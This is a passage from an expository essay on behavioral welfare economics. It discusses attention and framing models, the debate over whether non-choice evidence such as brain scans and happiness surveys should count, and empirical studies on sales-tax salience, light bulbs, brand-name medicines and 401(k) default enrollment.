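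This still requires an assumption about what she wants. If she enjoys winning on tails after a run of heads, she might make the same bets without any false belief. But it is usually safe to assume that bettors care about the money and not about which side of the coin pays it. The coin's odds are also known, so the analyst can check her belief against them. Norman and Norma have no comparable fact for determining whether s or u is utility.

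### How much the models pin down

Until recently, economists had seldom tested these models on real choices, partly because there are so many possibilities to check. With only four options, there are about 630 million ways to combine a ranking with a record of what the person notices on each menu. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) uses constraint programming, a computer science technique that rules out most combinations by logic and lists all those that fit the person's choices.

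Akgün and Gerasimou applied it to two online experiments that Paola Manzini ran with members of Ravelry, a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people chose among four knitted dresses, and in the other, 336 people chose among five ponchos. For 70 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second, a single ranking explained all of the person's choices. For the rest, Akgün and Gerasimou tested models of limited attention, overwhelming choice and shortlisting. In a shortlisting model, people first eliminate options by one criterion and then choose among the rest by another. The table shows the strictest version, in which both criteria are transitive.

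| | Limited attention | Overwhelming choice | Shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dresses:** inconsistent choosers it fits exactly | 91% | 62% | 5% |
| Simulated random choosers it fits exactly | 37% | 35% | 0.8% |
| Average number of explanations left per person | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| **Ponchos:** inconsistent choosers it fits exactly | 100% | 62% | 9% |
| Simulated random choosers it fits exactly | 100% | 21% | 0.2% |
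| Average number of explanations left per person | 79 | 53 | 32 |

The limited attention model fits every inconsistent chooser in the poncho experiment, but it also fits every simulated person who chose at random, so the fit is no evidence for the model. Participants never chose from menus of three, which gave the model a lot of freedom. Random choices are much less likely to fit the shortlisting model, but it explains few people's choices.

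The last row for each experiment counts explanations, which are complete specifications of the model, such as a ranking together with what the person notices on each menu. Several explanations may share a ranking. Akgün and Gerasimou greatly reduce the counts by dropping an attention-based explanation if there is another with the same ranking in which the person notices more. For the dresses, this reduces the average for limited attention from 1,932 to eight. It leaves a single explanation for two people, so the model does yield a complete ranking in rare cases.

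They compare these results with the ordinary model, in which people notice everything and maximize one ranking. That model fits none of the inconsistent choosers exactly. But an analyst who looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest of a person's choices usually has to discard only one or two, and typically finds just one such ranking. This gives more definite advice than the models that fit perfectly, but it treats the discarded choices as errors, and the single ranking may still be wrong.

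Bouacida and Martin, in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tested the common complaint that P* leaves too much unranked. Using standard data sets from the laboratory and the field, they found that two criteria that use no model of the decision process typically leave little ambiguity about what to select from each menu. This weakens the argument that economists need models to get precise answers. The supermarket example is still an objection to P*, because the precise answer P* gives there is wrong.

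### The cost of a price rise

The choice of model can change a policy estimate even if nobody chooses inconsistently. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel 2025) compares two explanations of why fewer people buy a good when its price rises. In the usual model, people differ in how much they value the good, and the buyers who value it least stop buying. In Patel's model, everyone has the same preferences, but each person ignores any good whose price is above her own threshold.

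Suppose that, out of 100 people, 60 buy a good at $4 and 40 buy it at $6, and that sales keep falling at this rate until nobody buys at $10. Under both models, the 40 people who keep buying when the price rises from $4 to $6 lose $2 each. The models disagree about the 20 who stop:

- In the usual model, those 20 people valued the good at between $4 and $6, so they lose $1 each on average. The total loss is $100.
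- In Patel's model, everyone values the good at $10 or more, since somebody buys it at every price below that. The 20 people who stop buying have overlooked something that was worth at least $6 more to them than they were paying. The total loss is at least $200.

If some people consider the good regardless of its price, the price at which sales stop is exactly what the good is worth to everyone. The analyst can then use sales at different prices to measure the loss, without surveys or experiments. Patel also proves that his model can explain any sales data that the usual model can, if buyers' incomes do not affect whether they want the good. In every such case, his model implies larger losses from a price rise than the usual model does.

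Real consumers probably differ in both tastes and attention, as Patel acknowledges, so the truth may lie between the two estimates. But an economist who reports only one of them has made a choice that cannot be based on the sales data alone.

### Agreement among models

A cautious analyst could keep every model that the data have not refuted and accept only the comparisons that hold under all of them. Rubinstein and Salant suggest the first step, collecting every ranking that fits at least one of these models. Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman do something similar within a single model. They rank one option above another only if every ranking that could have produced the choices does so.

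Since limited attention and overwhelming choice are both possible explanations, this analyst would leave x unranked against y and z, as P* does. To conclude more, she has to commit to one account of what the shopper notices. The right account can let her rank options that P* leaves unranked and correct P* where it is wrong, but the wrong one may lead her to recommend x to someone who likes it least.

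## Whether evidence other than choice should count

An economist could try to find out what a shopper noticed by tracking her eyes or asking her afterwards. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue that such evidence cannot refute an economic model or show whether the shopper is better off.

Gul and Pesendorfer were replying to neuroeconomists, who study how the brain makes decisions and hope to improve economics with brain scans and similar measurements. They don't object to economists who get ideas from psychology, and they have built a well-known model of temptation. In *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, Pesendorfer considers it standard economics to extend the theory of choice to variables that economists often ignore.

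### Two separate claims

Gul and Pesendorfer's claim about testing models runs as follows:

1. An economic model is a claim about what people choose. Its utility function summarizes their choices and does not describe their brains.
2. Suppose someone proposes a new model because of what brain scans show. It predicts either different choices from the old model or the same ones.
3. If the choices differ, economists can test the new model by watching what people choose, and the scans no longer matter.
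4. If the choices are the same, the new model adds nothing to economics.

Gul and Pesendorfer also argue that when an economist says a policy makes Norma better off, he means that she would choose its results. He takes her preferences as given and uses them to evaluate institutions such as markets. In their view, if he tells her that something else would make her happier, he is advising her to change her preferences or inviting someone in authority to overrule them. Gul and Pesendorfer call this "a form of social activism".

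A reader can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone might use eye tracking to test a model of attention and still judge welfare by choices. Someone else might agree that brain scans can't refute a model of choice, but think that happiness matters more than getting what one would choose.

### Testing models

The economists Andrew Caplin and Andrew Schotter published the essay in a volume with several replies. Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, objects that economists produce theories faster than they can test them. For example, people prefer betting on an urn with known odds to betting on one with unknown odds, and about a dozen theories explain this. He would take a theory more seriously if it also fitted what we know about the brain.

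Gul and Pesendorfer had written that neuroeconomists had no example of measuring something like risk aversion from a brain scan. Camerer answers with a study in which he and his colleagues used bets to estimate how much each person disliked unknown odds. The estimates were correlated with activity in one region of the brain. From this correlation, they predicted a value of 0.85 for people with no activity in that region. When they later tested patients with damage to the region, the patients' choices gave a value of 0.82.

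This example answers the complaint that none existed. It weakens the argument itself less, because the researchers used the patients' choices to confirm the prediction, as step 3 requires. They used the scans to decide which patients to test, and Camerer says nobody had thought of testing those patients before.

Eye tracking can also help separate two explanations for the same behavior. In some laboratory games, one player has private information and sends a message to another, who then acts on it. Inexperienced senders lie less than the standard theory predicts. They may feel guilty, or they may find it hard to work out how much to lie. Camerer and two colleagues recorded where players looked and how much their pupils widened, which is a sign of mental effort or arousal. A sender who feels guilty should look at what the other player stands to lose. The researchers tentatively concluded that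 senders found it hard to work out how much to lie. Camerer concedes that a long series of experiments on choices alone could have separated the two explanations, but he thinks it wasteful to ignore a faster method.

Hausman, who wrote a methodological chapter for the volume, had earlier compared this kind of argument to judging a used car by a test drive alone. A buyer cares only about how the car performs on the road, but he can't test it in every condition he will meet. He can learn something about how it will perform in the others by looking under the hood. Economists are in the same position when they use a model to predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried.

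Another example is the price of a financial asset, which depends both on what investors expect the asset to pay and on how much they dislike risk. *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), a post on the blog Noahpinion, points out that prices alone cannot show which of the two has changed, but that surveys of investors' expectations might. If the surveys also helped to predict later prices, they would be useful even to someone who cared only about behavior. The post also says that neuroscience had contributed little to economics by then, and that Gul and Pesendorfer had been right about how difficult it is to use.

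These replies justify using evidence other than choice as a shortcut when two models predict different choices in at least one situation, but they do not cover step 4, where the models predict the same choices in every situation.

### The same choices, different welfare

Bernheim constructs such a case with a formula inspired by Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation. A person who picks x from a menu X has well-being

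f(x) − α[max g(y) − g(x)],

where the maximum is over every option y in X. The function g measures how virtuous an option is, so the part in brackets is his guilt at not choosing the most virtuous one. The function f measures how good the option is for him apart from guilt, and α is the weight of guilt.

Theory A is that the man who splits a prize equally with his partner would rather have the money, and theory B is that he likes sharing. To illustrate with made-up numbers, let g be 1 for the equal split and 0 for keeping everything, and let α be 100.

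| | He chooses to share | He chooses to keep everything | A planner imposes the equal split | A planner gives him everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 5 | 10 − 100 = −90 | 5 | 10 |
| Theory B | 10 | 5 − 100 = −95 | 10 | 5 |

Both theories predict that he shares whenever he can. But if a planner decides for him, he has nothing to feel guilty about, and the theories differ on which split is better for him. Asking him which split to impose doesn't help, because he would feel guilty about asking for the whole prize.

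Botond Koszegi and Matthew Rabin conclude from cases like this that choices alone never identify welfare. Economists must also make an assumption about what well-being depends on, and they cannot check that assumption by observing choices. They usually assume that well-being depends only on what a person gets, not on what else was on the menu. Suppose a woman always avoids a painful death when she can. Without such an assumption, this would not show that she is worse off if she dies painfully with no escape, because she might conceivably prefer to have no escape. Koszegi and Rabin would use common sense to rule this out, and they still think that choices, combined with sensible assumptions, are the best basis for studying well-being. *How mindless is standard economics really?* similarly argues that economics in general has content no choice procedure can reveal and already uses other evidence.

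Gul and Pesendorfer can correctly reply that the difference between A and B doesn't matter if economists want only to predict what the man will do. They can also say that he is better off with the equal split because he would choose it, and in economics "better off" means nothing more than that. This is consistent, but it doesn't help a planner whose decision would leave the man free of guilt.

Other evidence could favor one of the theories. The man could rate his feelings after a computer imposes each split, as participants did in Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky's experiment on the act of choosing. If he felt better with the whole prize, that would support theory A. But a planner who relies on these ratings assumes that what matters to the man is how he feels. He might feel better with the whole prize and still think that sharing it is the better outcome.

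The Noahpinion post rejects Gul and Pesendorfer's claim about welfare for a different reason. It argues that economists have to decide how to add up different people's gains and losses, so every measure of welfare involves an opinion, and happiness is no more arbitrary a measure than choice. The argument holds for policies that help some people and hurt others, but it doesn't show that we need an opinion to say whether Norma alone is better off.

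### Happiness as the measure

Economists could measure welfare using evidence other than choice instead of choices themselves. More modestly, they could use such evidence to show that a particular choice was misinformed, or to predict what people would choose when their choices can't be observed. Bernheim accepts both modest uses but rejects replacing choices as the measure of welfare.

Economists who favor replacing choice with other evidence often assume that people feel an overall level of well-being, called experienced utility, and can report it. Bernheim doubts that this feeling exists. He thinks people construct both preferences and survey answers on the spot, but for different purposes. A person choosing for herself is trying to select what is best for her overall, which is also the planner's aim, while a person answering a survey is selecting words.

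Norma, for example, says at a party that wine would make her happier than soda, but she takes the soda because she has to drive home. Her answer leaves out the drive because of how she interprets "happier". A question about her satisfaction with life would cover more, but she would still have to decide how much each part of her life counts toward being "satisfied". When an online service asks users whether their time on it was well spent, their answers likewise depend on how they interpret "well spent".

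Some researchers avoid such broad questions by messaging people at random moments to ask how they feel. This would not settle the case of the woman who can have 10 units on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday. Her answers might confirm that the rewards give her those amounts of enjoyment, but she already knew that. She needs to know how much weight Wednesday's enjoyment should get on Tuesday. A researcher who adds up her answers gives the two days equal weight without evidence that they should count equally.

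People may also distort their answers. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with James Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but many rated times in the past that low. People also predicted that after a misfortune they would report more happiness than other respondents expected to feel.

People may change how they use a happiness scale when their circumstances change. Those who have had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, report being about as happy as everyone else, but they are often willing to pay large sums to have it reversed. Bernheim thinks they have probably come to treat their new condition as the middle of the scale. His explanation assumes that their willingness to pay is better evidence of their well-being than their survey answers, which a defender of happiness surveys would dispute.

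*Utility and Happiness* suggests another explanation. It divides happiness into a short-lived response to news about how one's life will go and a long-run mood. The long-run mood is one good among others, as health is. On this theory, the patients could be back in their usual mood and still have good reason to want the operation reversed.

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones investigated how often people would choose something other than what they expect to make them happier. They described pairs of options and asked people both questions in the title. One pair was a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed 6. On average, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier 83 percent of the time.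 Agreement ranged from well below 50 percent to above 95 percent, depending on the scenario, the people surveyed and the wording. The disagreements were systematic, as people's choices also reflected their sense of purpose, their control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status.

Mistaken forecasts of happiness cannot easily explain these disagreements, because people were choosing against their own forecasts. They either wanted something besides happiness or failed to act on their own judgment. The choices were hypothetical, and two unrelated answers about a pair of options could agree half the time, which makes agreement of 83 percent less impressive. But it still suggests that happiness data can help predict choices, even if the data are a poor replacement for the choices themselves.

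### Correcting and predicting choices

Nobody makes a choice that noticeably changes the risk of an oil spill, so an economist cannot observe what people would give up to prevent one. But she can compare reported well-being across places and incomes. If living on a polluted coast lowers people's average rating by 0.2 points, and an extra $1,000 a year raises it by 0.1, this suggests that people would pay about $2,000 a year for a clean coast.

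Reported well-being can also help to correct for mistakes in people's choices. If people underestimate how much a long commute will bother them, where they live is a poor guide to what they want. The well-being ratings of people with long commutes may be a better guide to where others would live if they knew what such a commute was like. Comprehension tests can help to correct for mistakes in financial decisions.

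Bernheim points out a practical difference between using happiness ratings to measure welfare and using them to predict choices, though the calculations may look the same. If questions about happiness and life satisfaction give conflicting results, someone measuring welfare has to decide which question is right, while someone predicting choices can use both, add measurements such as skin conductance, and see which combination predicts best. Bernheim reports experiments in which this greatly reduced both error and bias, compared with taking the ratings at face value. The analyst still needs some well-informed choices to fit her predictions to, because if she fits them to the choices of confused people, she will predict confused choices.

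### What brain data can support

Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, considers how far measurements of the brain can go. His example of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, shows why they need a model to interpret them. In simple learning tasks, the firing of dopamine neurons resembles a prediction error,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward, V is the value a person expects from her situation, and γ discounts the future. Suppose γ is 1 and a treat is worth 10, with nothing to follow. An unexpected treat gives δ = 10, and the neurons fire in a burst. If she fully expected the treat, V(now) is 10 and δ is 0, so there is no burst when it arrives. If she expected the treat and doesn't get it, δ is −10, and firing drops. Anyone who read the burst as a measure of benefit would conclude that a treat does no good when people know it is coming.

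Zhu therefore sets conditions for using brain data to judge welfare. The measurement must track the same quantity across different tasks and people. The data must rule out rival models that have different implications for welfare, or the researcher must acknowledge those models. The researcher must also state and defend a standard of welfare, and explain how a policy would use the evidence, including whether it is legitimate to classify people by their brains.

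When these conditions hold, brain data can separate two models that fit the same choices. They can also show when a cue affects a drug user, who may not report this accurately afterwards, and give some grounds for predicting behavior under a new policy. But they add nothing if economists can already measure the relevant bias from behavior, as they sometimes can when setting a tax to correct it. Supporters of Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, a major intervention against addiction, justified it without brain data.

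Zhu's paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment. Its most important limit is one that better scanners would not remove. In one model he discusses, a person acts on

λ u(long) + (1 − λ) u(short),

where u(long) and u(short) are her long-run and short-run utility, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the long run. Suppose a scan showed that λ falls whenever a reward is available immediately. This could explain why the woman takes the 10 on Tuesday, and it could help to predict when she will do so again. An analyst who judges her by long-run utility would say that the scan had caught her making a mistake. Another, who thinks that people plan too much, could accept the same scan and say that on Tuesday she finally stopped.

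## Measuring mistakes against informed or consistent choosers

An economist who recommends a tax to correct a mistake has to know how large the mistake is. Economists usually estimate this by picking a benchmark, either a frame in which people understand what they are buying or a group of people who already understand it. They treat the benchmark choices as correct and measure, in money, how far choices made outside the benchmark differ from them. Characterization failure can justify this if people understand something within the benchmark that they misunderstand outside it.

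Suppose a good sells for $5. A misinformed woman buys it because she values it at $6, but she would value it at $4 if she knew more, so she loses $1. An informed man values it at $5.50, so he buys it and gains $0.50. A $2 tax raises the price to $7, and neither buys. The tax saves her $1 and costs him $0.50, so together they gain $0.50, leaving aside any revenue from other buyers.

If there were three informed buyers like him for every misinformed one, the same tax would do more harm than good. A smaller tax would not help, because he stops buying at $0.50 and only a tax of more than $1 would stop her. Informing her would save her the $1 at no cost to him, but informing people is sometimes expensive or impossible.

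### Price tags that include the tax

In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) used choices made in one frame as their benchmark: they assumed that shoppers choose correctly when they can see the full price. They worked with a supermarket in Northern California where shelf prices left out a sales tax of 7.375 percent. For three weeks in 2006, they added a second tag showing the full price to about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants.

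Weekly sales in each tagged category fell by 2.2 units from a base of 29, or 7.6 percent, compared with untagged toiletries in the same store and toiletries in two other stores. The researchers estimated that a 1 percent price rise reduces sales of these products by 1.59 percent. If shoppers had been ignoring the tax completely, the tags should have reduced sales by 1.59 × 7.375 = 11.7 percent. If they had already allowed for it, the tags should have made no difference. The researchers' measure of attention is therefore

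θ = 1 − 7.6/11.7 = 0.35.

On average, shoppers responded to the tax as if it were about a third of its actual size.

This number affects how much harm economists attribute to the tax. A sales tax is wasteful when it stops people from buying things that are worth more to them than they cost to produce. If everyone reacts to 35 percent of the tax and the good takes up little of their income, the waste is θ², or 12 percent, of what it would be with full attention, because shoppers give up fewer purchases and the ones they give up were worth less to them. If instead 35 shoppers in 100 react fully to the tax and the other 65 ignore it, total sales would respond in the same way, but the waste would be 35 percent of the full-attention figure.

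The tags may have changed more than shoppers' understanding of the price. Chetty and colleagues worried that many new tags might put people off the aisle. Bernheim objected that a tag mentioning the tax might remind shoppers how much they dislike paying it. Evidence on beer helps address both concerns. American states put an excise tax on beer, which is included in the posted price, and most also charge a sales tax at the register. Using state data from 1970 to 2003, Chetty and colleagues found that a 1 percent price increase due to the excise tax reduced beer consumption by 0.84 percent on average, while the same increase due to the sales tax reduced it by only 0.03 percent. Nobody added tags to the beer, and posted beer prices do not remind drinkers of the government. The comparison is imperfect because sales taxes also apply to many other goods, but the gap remained large after the researchers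 adjusted for this.

They also showed students a photograph of products on the shelf and asked for the total bill for two of them. With ordinary tags, 18 percent came within 25 cents of the right answer, compared with 75 percent when the photograph showed the new tags. This suggests that people forget the tax when they add up prices, although a classroom exercise is only indirect evidence about shoppers.

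Some shoppers may never have known about the tax. *Salience and taxation* (2012), a reply that borrows the original paper's title, points out that 20 percent of the shoppers surveyed wrongly thought toothpaste was untaxed. It calculates that correcting such beliefs explains 31 percent of the fall in sales. The difference between forgetting a tax and not knowing about it matters for a theory of attention, but much less for the benchmark, because shoppers misjudge the price either way.

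### Informing people about light bulbs

Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, compared the same people's choices before and after informing them. Their 1,533 participants came from a nationally representative American panel. Each participant chose between incandescent bulbs and compact fluorescent bulbs, then the main efficient alternative, at a range of prices. The researchers then gave a randomly selected group information about energy costs and how long the bulbs last, and participants chose again.

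At baseline, participants would pay an average of $2.90 more for the fluorescent bulb than the incandescent. The information raised this premium by $2.30 and increased the fluorescent bulb's market share by about 12 percentage points. The $2.30 increase is small compared with the roughly $40 the bulb saves over its lifetime, so ignorance of the savings did not explain most of the reluctance to buy it.

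Market shares alone can hide mistakes. Suppose two people can buy something for $5. One values it at $6 and the other at $4, but if they were informed, these values would be reversed. Informing them would change who buys but leave the number of buyers at one, although both had been making a $1 mistake. Allcott and Taubinsky compared their results with a measure based on market shares, like the one in the supermarket study. At market prices, it captured only about half of the average mistake among people who were close to switching bulbs.

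To set a subsidy, a government needs to know the average mistake among the people whose choices the subsidy would change. Let c be the extra cost of producing the efficient bulb, s the subsidy and b the amount by which a buyer undervalues the bulb. Someone whom the subsidy only just persuades thinks the efficient bulb is worth c − s more to her than the other one. It is really worth c − s + b, and it costs c more to make, so the net gain from persuading her is

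(c − s + b) − c = b − s.

The government should therefore raise the subsidy until it equals the average b among people who would not buy if the subsidy were slightly smaller. Allcott and Taubinsky estimate that the best subsidy is about $3.

A ban on incandescent bulbs also changes the choices of people who strongly prefer them. Many participants would still have paid substantially more for an incandescent after learning about the savings. Allcott and Taubinsky concluded that misinformation and inattention alone did not justify a ban, because in most of their calculations these people's losses outweighed the gains to the misinformed. The main calculations leave out environmental effects.

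Each participant served as her own benchmark, so differences in taste between people cannot explain the change. But the researchers had to assume that the information corrected misunderstandings and did nothing else, which they describe as perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. Showing the total cost of each bulb in dollars might lead people to give more weight to money and less to the quality of the light. The information also might not correct every mistake. For example, people who overlook small savings spread over many years may still do so after seeing the total.

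Allcott and Taubinsky also gave similar information to shoppers in a home improvement store and found no significant effect on market share, with an upper limit of about 5 percentage points. Shoppers who weren't given the information may have read about the bulbs in the store anyway, or the information may have had less influence in a busy aisle. If real shoppers make smaller mistakes than the online participants did, the case for a ban is even weaker, and the best subsidy is probably below $3.

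### What pharmacists buy

Economists can also use experts as a benchmark. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2014) studied headache remedies in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*. A national brand and a store brand of these remedies can be physically the same, yet the store brand may cost only a third as much, according to NBER's *Informed Shoppers and Brand Premiums* (2014). Pharmacists chose the national brand 9 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the average consumer. If the pharmacists are right that the brand adds nothing, a shopper who pays $6 for pills available for $2 loses $4.

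The researchers used the experts' choices to predict what everyone would buy if they were as well informed. According to Pink Sheet (2013), they estimated in a 2013 draft that the national brands' share of the headache remedy market would fall by 55 percent and total spending on these remedies by 15 percent.

This benchmark is the most vulnerable of the three to differences in taste, because pharmacists are different people from their customers. When Alabama Public Radio (2013) asked people why they had bought a branded painkiller, one man said he didn't want his wife to think he was cheap, and a woman said Bayer reminded her of her grandmother. A lawyer thought avoiding the need to compare products was worth a couple of extra dollars. Each could have preferred the brand without being wrong about the pills. Pharmacists may care less about such things, or may not need to spend time comparing,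 in which case the gap between 9 and 26 percent overstates the mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that expertise matters in other fields too. For staples such as salt and sugar, national brands' share of spending is 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among demographically similar people who aren't chefs. Bronnenberg and colleagues extended the analysis to 50 health categories and 241 food and drink categories, and concluded that mistakes explain a sizable share of the extra people pay for brands of health products, but much less for most food and drink. One of the researchers, Jesse Shapiro, told the radio station that he buys Heinz ketchup because he thinks it is better than the store brand. An expert who switched to store-brand ketchup, unlike one who switched to store-brand aspirin, might just have a different taste.

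### People who choose the same thing either way

For many frames, the analyst has no informed choices to use as a benchmark. When people's choices depend on which option is the default or comes first on a list, they may understand the options equally well either way. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, therefore use as their benchmark people who would choose the same option in either frame. Their method works even if the analyst observes each person only once and so cannot tell directly who is consistent.

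Suppose 80 percent of people choose A when the frame favors A, and 45 percent choose A when it favors B. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- Frame separability: what a person prefers does not depend on the frame.
- Frame exogeneity: the people who see one frame are comparable to those who see the other, as they would be if a coin toss decided who saw which.
- The consistency principle: anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers it.
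- Frame monotonicity: the frame never pushes anyone away from the option it favors.

Anyone who chooses A when the frame favors B would also choose A when the frame favors A, so 45 percent always choose A. By the same reasoning, the 20 percent who choose B when the frame favors A always choose B. The other 35 percent follow the frame. Among the consistent choosers, the share who prefer A is

45 / (45 + 20) = 69 percent.

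The share of the whole population who prefer A is between 45 percent (if all the frame-followers prefer B) and 80 percent (if they all prefer A).

Averaging the two frames would give a lower figure than the 69 percent. Suppose A is a yes vote in a referendum that needs a two-thirds majority, and the frames are two wordings of the question. If half the voters see each wording, the measure fails with 62.5 percent of the vote, although more than two-thirds of the voters unaffected by the wording support it. The frame-followers pull the average toward one half because they vote yes on one wording and no on the other.

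Monotonicity rules out contrarians, who might reject an option because someone seems to be steering them toward it. Suppose 10 percent of people are contrarians. They look like consistent choosers in the data because they choose A when the frame favors B, and B when it favors A. Only 35 percent of people always choose A and 10 percent always choose B, so the share of consistent choosers who prefer A is 35/45, or 78 percent. In this example, any number of contrarians raises that share, so 69 percent is the lowest it can be. Allowing for any number of contrarians also makes the range for the whole population much wider, from 25 to 100 percent. Goldin and Reck show that without monotonicity, most people could prefer B even if most choose A in both frames.

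The consistency principle is harder to defend, because people can make the same mistake in both frames. Suppose some people turn down a savings account because they don't understand compound interest, whether or not the account is the default. The method removes only the errors that the frame causes, so it counts their consistent refusals as preferences.

### Estimating what the frame-followers want

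P* does not rank A and B for frame-followers. Goldin and Reck recognize that an analyst who doubts that frame-followers have any preference between the two can stop at the 69 percent. To go further, she must assume that they have one and find evidence of what it is.

One way to estimate what frame-followers want is to look at consistent choosers of the same age, income, sex and race. If both want the same things, the analyst can estimate preferences within each demographic group and adjust for the number of frame-followers in it. Goldin and Reck note that studies using experts as a benchmark rely on a similar assumption.

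Another way is to change how easily the frame influences people without changing what they want. Researchers might give people more time to choose, or make some of them memorize a ten-digit number first so that they have less attention for the choice. In the earlier example, suppose a simpler form narrows the gap, so that 60 percent choose A when the frame favors A and 50 percent when it favors B. With this form, 50 percent always choose A and 40 percent always choose B. It has made another 25 percent of people consistent, with 5 percent preferring A and 20 percent preferring B. Only 20 percent of these newly consistent choosers prefer A, compared with 69 percent of those who were consistent before. This would be a reason not to assume that the remaining frame-followers prefer A as often as the original consistent choosers do.

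The analyst can also use a model of why people follow the frame. If switching away from a default takes effort, people will switch only when they care enough about the difference between the options. The people who follow the frame would then be those with the least at stake, and their preferences would be more evenly divided between the options than everyone else's.

In the 2018 working-paper version, Goldin and Reck apply their method to an American company that changed the default in its retirement plan. Before April 1998, new employees had to sign up to participate, and 49 percent did. Afterwards, the company enrolled them unless they opted out, and 86 percent participated. If the four assumptions hold, 63 percent of employees were consistent, and 78 percent of those preferred to enroll. The table shows how the results for everyone else depend on the analyst's assumptions.

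| Assumptions | Frame-followers who prefer to enroll | All employees who prefer to enroll |
|---|---|---|
| All except monotonicity | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | 35–100% |
| All four | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | 49–86% |
| All four, and consistent employees are at least as keen to enroll as frame-followers | 0–78% | 49–78% |
| All four, and frame-followers want the same as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
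| All four, and frame-followers in each such group are those with the least at stake | 56% | 69% |

The last two rows are quite close for employees as a whole, but they differ by 15 points for the frame-followers, the only employees whose enrollment the default changes.

These employees seem to differ from their consistent colleagues. Employees earning over $50,000 were 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also 41 points more likely to prefer enrollment. The 78 percent figure probably overstates the share of all employees who want to enroll, because it gives too much weight to the better paid.

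An explanation like Patel's, in which people differ only in what they notice, would work here only if some consistent choices were mistakes. Under the first default, 49 percent of employees opted in, and under the second, 14 percent opted out, so the people who actively chose did not all want the same thing.

Goldin and Reck estimate that a majority of employees who were under 30 and earned less than $20,000 preferred not to enroll. This could be sensible, because employees had to stay two years to keep the company's matching contributions. Groups whose members were more likely to stay that long were also more likely to prefer enrollment, and the relationship was strong. But Goldin and Reck also raise the possibility that young and low-paid employees are more prone to present bias, and comparing groups cannot rule this out. If they are, an economist who accepts the long-run criterion would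 say that some of those who consistently refused were making a mistake, and that the method's benchmark included their mistakes.

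## Default options in retirement savings plans

Many American employees can save for retirement through a 401(k) plan, which puts part of each paycheck into an account with tax advantages. Employers often add a matching contribution, such as 50 cents for every dollar the employee puts in, up to 6 percent of pay. Some employers enroll only those who sign up. Others use automatic enrollment, in which a new employee who does nothing contributes at a default rate to a default fund. The employer picks the rate and the fund, and the employee can change either or drop out.

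In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a company whose switch to automatic enrollment raised participation in its retirement plan from 49 to 86 percent. The switch was a natural experiment because employees hired before and after it could choose from the same contribution rates, but only those hired afterward were enrolled if they did nothing. Goldin and Reck later divided the same company's employees into consistent choosers and people who follow the frame.

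The default also affected how much people saved. Madrian and Shea, quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011), report that the vast majority of participants under automatic enrollment kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination that only a tiny fraction of those who had signed up for themselves had picked. Chicago Booth's *Savings in America* notes that many employees who stayed with the default missed part of the employer's match. Automatic enrollment brought in people who would have saved nothing, but it probably also led some people to save less than they would have chosen to.

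### Why people stay

Madrian and Shea attribute this behavior partly to inertia and partly to employees who took the default as investment advice. Inertia can have several causes. To compare them, economists use an as-if opt-out cost, which is how costly leaving the default would have to be to explain why people stay. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and mistakes*, note that this cost may be a real loss to the person or only a convenient modeling device.

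Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, compare five explanations. Let Δ be what an employee would gain by moving from the default to the rate he likes best, and γ the real cost of the effort. In four of their models, he opts out if

Δ ≥ D × γ.

The multiplier D depends on the frame in which he decides, and D × γ is his as-if opt-out cost.

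| Explanation | Multiplier D | What would lower D |
|---|---|---|
| Effort alone | 1 | Nothing |
| Procrastination that he foresees | 1/β | Deciding in advance |
| Procrastination that he doesn't foresee | (1/β − κ)/(1 − κ) | Deciding in advance, or seeing what delay will lead to |
| Inattention | 1 + χ/γ | Anything that draws his attention to the plan |

A present-biased employee makes the effort today and benefits later, so he compares the effort, γ, with the discounted gain, βΔ. If β is 0.6, as it was for the woman with the Tuesday reward, $30 of effort will stop him from making any change worth less than $50 to him. If he decided a week in advance, the effort would also be in the future, so β would cancel out and he would opt out for any gain over $30.

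Procrastination has a stronger effect on someone who wrongly expects to fill in the form soon. Let κ, between 0 and 1, be the weight he gives to that expectation. He thinks that acting today gains him only the fraction 1 − κ of Δ, because he expects to get the rest anyway. He also thinks it spares him some effort later, which he values today at βκγ. So he acts today only if

β(1 − κ)Δ ≥ (1 − βκ)γ,

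and dividing by β(1 − κ) gives the multiplier in the table. With β at 0.6 and κ at 0.9, D is about 7.7, so $30 of effort has the same effect as a cost of $230.

An inattentive employee ignores the plan unless the gain exceeds the effort by some threshold χ. Anchoring, the fifth explanation, does not fit the formula because the default changes which rate the employee thinks is best. Someone who would otherwise choose 8 percent might choose 6 percent because the default is 3 percent.

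These explanations lead to different judgments of the same behavior. If an employee stays at the default only because switching takes effort, he is right to stay, and forcing him to choose would hurt him. If he stays because he never thinks about the plan, he might gain a lot from having to choose. If the default has changed the contribution rate he wants, the analyst has to decide whether to judge his welfare by the rate he wants now or the one he would have wanted otherwise.

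### Ten workers and three policies

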